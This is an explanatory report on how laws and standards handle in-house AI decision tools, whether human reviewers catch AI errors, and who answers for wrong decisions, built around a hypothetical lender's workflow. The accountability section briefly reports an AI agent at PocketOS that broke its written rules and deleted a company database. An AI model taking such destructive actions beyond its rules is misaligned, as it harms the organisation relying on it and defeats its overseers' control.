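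After launch, the system must keep automatic logs, and the lender must retain them for at least six months. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Smaller firms can use simplified documentation. A borrower who suffers a significant adverse effect can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision, which would be hard to give if nobody had kept the income figure from step two.

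For most uses on the list, no outsider has to examine the system before launch. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. So the same organisation decides whether the tool is high-risk, chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and certifies the result. The Act is weaker than the 2011 bank guidance in that it doesn't require the person who signs to be independent of the person who wrote the prompts. But a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. Authorities can also order a system out of use.

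Technical standards could fill in some of what the Act leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. For now, a builder can get detailed guidance on organising its procedures but not on how many hardship cases to test.

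### A 16-month delay, and longer for existing tools

The EU gave the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The duties for uses on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

A tool that is already running may be exempt for longer, because systems in service before a cut-off date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines put that date at 2 August 2026, but the Commission wrote them before the July amendments. Public authorities must bring their existing systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, but a private lender that never redesigns its workflow has no deadline.

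The lender therefore needs to know what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model after the supplier retires it probably would. Turning on automatic refusals changes a setting more than a design, but an authority might argue that it gave the system a new purpose and so created a new high-risk system. The rule also gives the lender a reason to keep an old workflow even when a redesign would make it more accurate.

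### The rule for US federal agencies

On 3 April 2025, the day DOGE finished terminating the humanities grants, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices, including testing, to "high-impact" AI, whether they buy it or develop it themselves. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety, or access to credit, jobs and government services.

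Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use. If they can't see the underlying model or data, they must test it by other means, such as querying it and observing the answers. Anyone at the Department of Veterans Affairs could have tested the contract tool this way, using contracts whose value they already knew.

An agency must also complete an impact assessment, which includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and a named official must accept the risk. The other practices cover monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. Together, these requirements come closer to a bank's model validation than anything Colorado or California requires of private firms.

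Agencies can avoid the minimum practices in three ways. First, an agency can run a small pilot without them if its chief AI officer certifies and tracks the pilot. Second, the same officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary. Third, an agency can conclude that the output isn't a "principal basis" for the decision, which leaves the least record. Justin Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and the veterans' department said that staff reviewed its tool's list. Officials who sincerely held those views might never have started the process.

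There is little evidence on how well agencies comply. The clearest numbers come from the government-wide AI inventory for 2024, when a similar Biden administration rule applied. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and obtained extra time for roughly 200 of those that could affect people's rights or safety, so a large share of the riskiest systems were running before they met the minimum requirements. These figures predate M-25-21, so they don't show whether agencies did better under it. Waiver counts would also be hard to interpret, because an agency with none might have complied fully or might have classified very few systems as high-impact.

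### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement dropped the duties that would have made a lender examine the AI tool itself. The legislature removed the requirements for organisations to run risk management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

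The new law gives customers information and a chance to object. It starts on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay it. A lender whose workflow materially influences hardship decisions must notify borrowers before using it. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the workflow's role in plain language and explain how to get further details, including the tool's version and the kinds of data it used. The borrower can ask the lender to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, but the lender has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

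Suppose the workflow has misread a weekly wage as a monthly one. The first notice may tell the borrower only that the lender used "income data from payslips". The borrower would have to request the actual data, notice the wrong figure and ask for a correction. People who have just lost a job may not do all this, and those who do will correct only their own cases. The law doesn't require the lender to test the workflow before launch or to look for other borrowers with the same problem.

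Colorado's law excludes a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or draft material for human review, such as the analyst's first prompt. A version that ranks requests is probably covered, because the law lists ranking among the ways software can materially influence a decision. The workflow may therefore have become subject to the law without anyone at the lender noticing.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation looks fixable, the attorney general must first give the lender 60 days to correct it, unless the lender acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 to carry out the law in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that budget, the state will probably depend on complaints to find violations.

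California's privacy agency issued rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out. They must also assess the privacy risks, and have until the end of 2027 to do so for uses that began before the rules took effect.

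A risk assessment falls short of testing whether the tool gives right answers. The rules come closest to requiring such a test in hiring. An employer can refuse to let applicants opt out if it uses the tool only to assess how well they would do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. To rely on this exception, an employer would need evidence that the tool works, and testing is the obvious way to get it.

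California's definition is narrower than Colorado's. It covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer that believes its recruiters do this will conclude that the rules don't apply. The hardship workflow would mostly be exempt regardless, because California's privacy law excludes personal information subject to the federal financial privacy law. That exemption wouldn't cover the same lender's CV filter.

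### What happened when New York employers classified their own tools

New York City already has a law that relies on employers to recognise whether it covers their software. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool, whether bought or built in-house, must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

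The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and a program that chose at random would probably do well. Even so, the law requires an outsider to examine data about the tool before it is used. The other laws described here generally don't require that for a CV filter.

The city's rules narrowed the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. The employer decides whether its own use of the tool meets any of these conditions.

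For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit report. Some probably used no software that the law covers, and others may have decided that their recruiters made the final decisions. An outsider can't distinguish those employers from ones that ignored the law, because neither group publishes audit reports. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

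The employers also had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply. Publishing an audit that shows a gap between groups could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the city's penalties are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. A cautious lawyer might advise an employer not to use a tool that needs an audit, or to describe the tool as one factor among many.

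In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors tested the city's helpline, staff failed to direct three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools to the right department.

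The two studies support each other. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many silent employers were breaking the law, and the audit suggests that a closer look would find more violations than the city did. But 17 cases among 32 companies don't establish a rate for all employers, because they were only potential violations and the companies weren't a random sample. The evidence about complaints applies more broadly. Applicants rarely know what software rejected them, so two complaints in two years are a poor measure of how many employers complied.

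### Voluntary standards and certificates

An organisation can also follow a voluntary standard. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and correct problems. Independent certification firms can check whether it does so, and their certificates increasingly appear in sales material.

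A certificate is evidence that the organisation has such procedures and follows them, at least in the cases the auditor looked at, but it doesn't establish that any particular workflow makes correct decisions. The organisation also chooses which departments and activities the certificate covers, so a lender could have its mobile app team certified and leave out its hardship department.

Even if the whole lender is certified, the auditor might not have examined the hardship workflow, because auditors look at samples. If the lender lists 40 AI tools and the auditor examines five at random, the workflow has a 12.5% chance of being picked. If it isn't on the list, the chance is close to zero. If the auditor does pick it, they will mainly check whether somebody assessed it as the lender's procedures require, so a lender whose procedure calls for a 30-case trial could pass.

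Certification still has some value. A lender that had followed the standard would have assigned responsibility for the workflow and had a process for correcting faults, so an officer who found a misread wage would have known whom to tell. Someone who wants to rely on a certificate should ask what it covers and request the workflow's test results separately.

Organisations can't be certified in this way against the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, but it covers testing in more detail. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of AI systems, demonstrate that each one is valid and reliable before deployment, and document how far the results apply to other conditions. It also recommends involving assessors who did not develop the system. A lender that followed these recommendations would have found most of the problems with the analyst's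 trial, but the framework carries no penalty for lenders that don't follow it.

NIST's work on agents in 2026 has concentrated on security. In January it asked for information about protecting agents from attacks and misuse, and in February it started an initiative on standards for agents. It also proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they may access. This project could help prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS, where an agent found an access key with far too many permissions, but it would do little for a borrower if a properly authorised workflow wrongly refused them.

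Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, January 2026) covers both problems. The framework is voluntary and applies to organisations that build their own agents as well as those that buy them. It advises them to limit in advance what an agent can do and access, name the people who are accountable, and introduce agents gradually. It also advises them to test before deployment whether the agent completes its task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. The policy test matters most for the hardship workflow, because a workflow can complete every step and still apply the wrong rule.

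### When the duties begin

| Rule | Does it cover in-house tools? | Testing before use | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from 2 December 2027 for listed uses) | Yes, if the purpose is on the high-risk list | Required, against thresholds the builder sets | Usually the builder, supervised by national authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and withdrawal |
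| M-25-21 (federal agencies) | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for a high-impact decision | Required, unless waived | A reviewer within the agency | The agency must stop using the tool |
| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, if the tool materially influences the decision | None | The attorney general | Usually 60 days to fix it, then penalties |
| California (from 1 January 2027 for existing uses) | Yes, if it replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | A privacy risk assessment, but no general accuracy test | The privacy agency and the attorney general | Fines for each violation |
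| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, if it substantially assists or replaces judgement in hiring or promotion | A bias audit within the past year | An independent auditor and the city | Penalties of up to $1,500 for each violation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the organisation includes them | As its own procedures specify | A certification firm, if it hires one | It may lose the certificate |
| NIST and Singapore frameworks | Yes | Recommended | Nobody outside | No penalty |

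Every legal duty in the table depends on a phrase such as "intended purpose", "principal basis" or "materially influences", and the organisation that built the tool is the first to decide whether it applies. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to hadn't considered that their software might be making decisions, and a fine of 3% of turnover doesn't deter a manager who hasn't considered this.

Builders also have an incentive to misclassify their tools. Classifying its workflow as high-risk would give the hardship team months of immediate work, whereas calling it a productivity aid would have consequences only if somebody outside the team later found out and disagreed. The EU's requirement to document and register exempt systems reduces this imbalance only for builders who recognise that their tool is on the list, because those who never check have no document for an authority to request.

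An honest answer can also go out of date. The analyst could reasonably have concluded that none of these laws imposed any significant duty on the lender for the first prompt. Under Colorado's definition, that conclusion no longer held once refusals went out automatically, but the lender had no obvious occasion to reclassify the tool.

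## Does human review catch the errors?

Organisations that use software to help decide cases often say that a person approves every decision. The lender could say the same if it stopped sending refusals automatically at five o'clock and made an officer click "approve" on each letter. That would protect borrowers only if officers noticed the workflow's mistakes. In experiments, people notice some kinds of mistake much more often than others, and they sometimes change good advice for the worse.

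### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, even when information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer signs a refusal although the payslip in the file is marked "weekly". In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software didn't prompt them, as when a summary leaves out a doctor's letter and the officer never looks for one.

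Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

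People also override good advice. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which works through lending scenarios, warns that a loan officer may reject an applicant whom a model correctly rated as low risk. If officers do this more often to some groups than to others, the groups they do it to more often would be better off without the review.

### Caseworkers who saw wrong suggestions

The experiment closest to the lender's problem is about food benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits, with about four years' experience on average, 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about who qualifies and what recipients must report. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied the number of wrong suggestions from none to 21.

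Chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers overall. Caseworkers got 49% of the questions right alone and 76% with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. But on the questions the researchers used to study wrong suggestions, caseworkers working alone got 38% right, while those who saw a wrong suggestion got about 19% right. Accuracy on the easy questions in that set fell by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers probably missed questions they would have got right alone. That figure is less certain because there were only four easy questions.

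The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed its suggestions about as often whether it was good or bad, so they rejected a lot of correct advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, the caseworkers did worse than if they had accepted every suggestion.

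If the lender's workflow is right 95% of the time, reviewers like these would make its decisions worse. But the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and they typically spent 37 seconds on a question. An officer who has the payslip and the written policy has a much better basis for disagreeing with the workflow.

### Reviewers who could check the source

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested people who did have the source in front of them. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and asked whether each figure was right. An officer who compares an extracted income with a payslip does much the same job.

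The workers caught 82% of the planted errors with a garbled number and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of those with a figure that broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rules were on every screen. At the lender, an officer might therefore notice a mistyped income but miss that the workflow had ignored the policy's clause on parental leave. Hardship officers should know their policy better than online workers know emissions accounting, but the lender would have to test that.

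Beck and colleagues also made half the workers enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers rejected fewer figures overall. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same. For the lender, missing a wrong refusal matters more than overturning a correct one, so requiring officers to give a written reason on the form for every override could do harm. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect, though it was only 75 pence. Workers who disliked AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

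The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors is less clear. In one analysis by Beck and colleagues, workers who took longer missed fewer errors, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. The workers also chose their own pace, so the experiment can't show what a time limit would do. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to decide.

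### Do explanations and warnings help?

One possible remedy is to have the model explain its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12 percentage points higher than those without AI.

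Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with hardly any explanation. The reasoning seems to have helped more by persuading them to accept correct advice. Results were worst when the model listed five possible diagnoses. Radiologists then followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because the list looked complete. The lender therefore shouldn't assume that a fluent paragraph of reasons will help an officer catch a wrong refusal.

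Training people to evaluate AI output critically isn't enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. Half could consult sound ChatGPT recommendations on six cases, and half could consult recommendations with errors planted in three. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

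A later trial suggests that warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases, again with three flawed recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the traffic light and the accuracy figure separately. If the lender used such lights, its officers might stop reading files marked green.

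### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the workflow decides 2,000 requests a month and gets 5% of them wrong. An officer spends three minutes reviewing each decision and catches 60% of the errors, about the rate at which reviewers found errors in spreadsheets. Each month, the officer would spend 100 hours on review and correct 60 of the 100 wrong decisions, and the other 40 would reach borrowers.

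This assumes that the officer never spoils a correct decision. More generally, the number of wrong decisions left is

*N* × [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*],

where *N* is the number of requests, *e* the workflow's error rate, *c* the share of errors the officer catches, and *s* the share of correct decisions the officer wrongly changes.

| Assumptions | Wrong decisions left | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
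| 5% errors, 60% caught, 3 minutes each | 40 | 100 |
| The officer catches 30% | 70 | 100 |
| The workflow gets 2% wrong | 16 | 100 |
| The workflow gets 10% wrong | 80 | 100 |
| The officer also spoils 2% of correct decisions | 78 | 100 |
| 15 minutes each, if that raises the catch rate to 80% | 20 | 500 |
| Two independent officers, 3 minutes each | 16 | 200 |

Because 1,900 of the decisions are correct, the officer would create as many errors as the review removed by wrongly changing just over 3% of them. A more accurate workflow makes this harder to avoid. At an error rate of 1%, the officer would catch 12 errors, and wrongly changing only 0.6% of the correct decisions would cancel out that gain. The lender would also be paying for more than eight hours of reading for each error caught.

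Halving the workflow's error rate would leave 20 wrong decisions, and so would raising the officer's catch rate from 60% to 80%. Fixing the prompt would probably take less time, because the lender does it once, whereas slower reading would add hundreds of hours of work every month.

A second officer helps less than the table suggests if both officers miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose half of the workflow's 100 errors are garbled numbers and half are misapplied rules, and the first officer catches each kind at the rate Beck and colleagues found. That officer would catch about 57 errors, and roughly four-fifths of the rest would be misapplied rules. A second officer with the same understanding of the policy wouldn't find many of those.

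Even 60% may be optimistic. In most of the experiments with planted errors, between 30% and 57% of the suggestions in the scored cases were wrong, so participants saw mistakes often. An officer at the lender would see one wrong draft in 20 and might stop expecting any.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the tool or asking whether to use one at all. The lender's manager could likewise cite the officer's approval as a reason to skip a 300-case test.

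Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence.

A European Commission study supports Green's doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published the findings. An earlier EU Policy Lab account says they largely ignored the advice, so automation bias alone does not explain the result. They also brought their own biases to the decisions.

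Defenders of human review reply that some reviewers catch errors and that better design helps. Green cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow risk scores when a technical fault had made them wrong. Those staff had other information about the families, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles had only the question and the suggestion. The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that changing what reviewers see can improve their decisions.

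These results are consistent with Green's proposal, which allows human oversight when there is evidence that it works, but they count against the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The remaining dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Green's position is stronger, because the share of errors that reviewers catch varies so widely between tasks that an organisation can't know its own rate without measuring it.

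### When review counts as a control

Officers need enough time to read each file. In three minutes, an officer can compare one payslip with one figure, but probably can't read a doctor's letter and check the policy too. Officers also need the source documents. If they see only the workflow's summary, they can't tell what it left out.

Officers must be able to refuse the workflow's output. At the NEH, the acting chairman objected to some terminations, but DOGE staff overruled him. The court found that those staff had done no meaningful review themselves. Officers must also face no penalty for disagreeing with the workflow, since even a mild one could discourage them from doing so. If the lender ranks officers by letters per hour, an officer who stops to phone a borrower ranks lower and may still take the blame for any error that gets through.

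The lender also has to measure how well the review works. It can mix 50 cases with known errors into a month's drafts and remove them before any letter goes out. If officers catch 30, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. Officers should know about the test but not which cases are planted. The planted errors should include misapplied rules, because testing only with garbled numbers would overstate the catch rate. A panel should also read a sample of the decisions that officers changed, to estimate how many correct decisions they replace with wrong ones.

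*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for employers subject to the EU's AI Act, includes an item on whether the employer logs overrides and uses them to update the system. Without that step, the lender's officers could have to correct the same error in reading payslips every week.

### Approving each case or monitoring many

Reviewing each decision before it takes effect can protect a borrower, but it is a poor way to spot patterns across decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI. HR Dive reports that they picked white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias, whichever group it favoured. Each recommendation may have looked reasonable alone, but someone comparing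 hundreds of them could have seen the difference between groups.

Monitoring looks for patterns across many decisions. One person could compare refusal rates for weekly-paid and monthly-paid borrowers, and would see a payslip-reading fault that an officer handling single files might mistake for a run of weak applications. That person could also read a random 200 files a month, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each. At a 5% error rate, the sample would contain about ten wrong decisions, so correcting them would help few of the 100 borrowers affected. But if six of the ten involved weekly wages, the lender would know to repair step two and reopen earlier refusals of weekly-paid borrowers. Under the ICO's draft guidance, decisions that the lender only monitored would still count as solely automated.

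The lender could combine the two by having officers check only the refusals. If the workflow refuses a fifth of requests, officers could spend 15 minutes on each of the 400 refusals in the same 100 hours that a three-minute check of every request takes. Suppose half of the 100 errors are wrong refusals, and the longer check raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%. Then 10 borrowers a month would wrongly lose relief instead of 20. But all 50 wrong approvals would go through instead of 20, so the lender would need monitoring to limit them.

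## Who answers when the decision is wrong?

Even if the lender's officers spend 15 minutes on every refusal, about ten borrowers a month could wrongly lose relief. Suppose one of them earns $600 a week and the workflow mistook that for a monthly wage. There are then three questions: which organisation has to correct the mistake, which person inside it has to explain what happened, and whether the borrower can find out and object. Answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, a court can order a company to compensate someone without learning who in the company set up the software.

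### Is anyone really responsible?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, knew and could have done. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole group equally, because that ignores how much more some members did than others.

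In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this to software and added three more obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim to own their software while refusing liability for it. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Faulty code, missing hardware safeguards and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed.

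When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find who is responsible for it. Andreas Matthias, another philosopher, argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either of them. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". The workflow doesn't learn from the lender's cases, but the analyst's position is similar because nobody could have told from the prompt that the model would misread a payslip marked "wk".

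The usual reply is that people chose the system, configured it and gave it power. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, calls autonomy "an engineered condition", since somebody picks the model, writes its instructions, issues its logins and decides which actions need approval. This is a good reply in the lender's case. Although the analyst could not foresee this particular error, a manager let the workflow refuse people when anyone could foresee that testing it on 30 tidy cases would leave some errors.

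The reply is weaker when an organisation has tested a system well and an unforeseeable error still occurs. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but someone can still have a duty to explain the error and correct the borrower's account, because people can be answerable for a decision without being at fault.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has described the opposite danger, in which blame lands on a person who had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention centred more on the operators' and pilots' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them. At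 the lender, the obvious person to take the blame is the officer whose name is on the letter, especially if that officer had only three minutes and a summary to work from.

### What courts and regulators have decided

Courts and regulators have mostly avoided this debate by holding the organisation liable. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. It linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

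In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He rejected that argument because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

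Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. It also concerned misleading information, whereas the hardship workflow makes decisions. But the standard of reasonable care matters for in-house builders, because an organisation that has tested its tool properly can cite that testing in its defence.

A Massachusetts case is closer to the hardship workflow because it involves a lender. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the state (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest used scoring models and fixed rules to approve, refuse and price loans. In the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. Earnest required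 someone to certify to its compliance officer that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but according to the state, the officer never received a certificate.

The Earnest settlement shows that a regulator will treat a failure to test as the company's own conduct. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing, so the settlement does not prove the facts or decide the legal questions.

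Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has taken the same position on AI agents. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) also reports that Ferguson placed responsibility on the people who operate AI.

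Ferguson added that when companies had claimed an agent escaped their control, the audit trails showed it following instructions. But Brinsa notes that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules, though it used only the access PocketOS had given it. Nobody told the hardship workflow to misread wages. A better basis for holding the organisation responsible is that it gave the tool the power to act, which is true in all these cases.

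Brinsa also cautions that no rule, statute or court ruling yet backs Ferguson's statement. In April Ferguson had told Congress that the FTC should not be an all-purpose AI regulator (Koenig, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, 2026). The FTC also has no authority over banks, so it could pursue the lender only if the lender is not a bank. There is now a federal ruling for government bodies, in the humanities grant case, and Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) treats it as a warning to companies too.

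### Can the lender pass the liability to its supplier?

A supplier can also be liable if it takes over part of the decision. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and every company rejected him, often within minutes. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers, in February 2023. He argued that Workday was legally the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf.

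The court found this plausible enough for the case to continue. According to Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*, the court relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority to reject candidates the employers had given it. FMG Law explains that in June 2026 the court also let disability claims proceed, based on the allegation that the software might penalise signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Duane Morris notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits, so nobody has yet established that Workday's software discriminated.

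The lender would struggle to use this argument against the company that supplies its language model. Workday sold a product for screening applicants, whereas the model's supplier sold a general tool and had no part in the hardship policy. The lender's analyst wrote the instructions that had the model make decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026) says that Colorado's revised law explicitly allows AI companies to be held liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause. However, a misread wage isn't necessarily discrimination.

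If a supplier shares liability, the borrower can sue a second company, but the two companies may argue over who pays. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* lists disputes over indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) among the risks of the Workday case.

### Why liability may leave nobody answerable inside

Because the company pays the compensation, Rivers didn't need to ask who had built or checked Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. An Air Canada representative had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The decision doesn't name anyone responsible for making that update.

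The Earnest settlement also does not assign responsibility for past conduct. In return for the payment and Earnest's promises, the state gave up its civil claims over that conduct against the company, its officers and its employees. But Earnest must now appoint a chairperson responsible for its algorithm oversight team and a steward for the fixed rules that reject applicants automatically, so the state will know whom to ask if a similar problem occurs.

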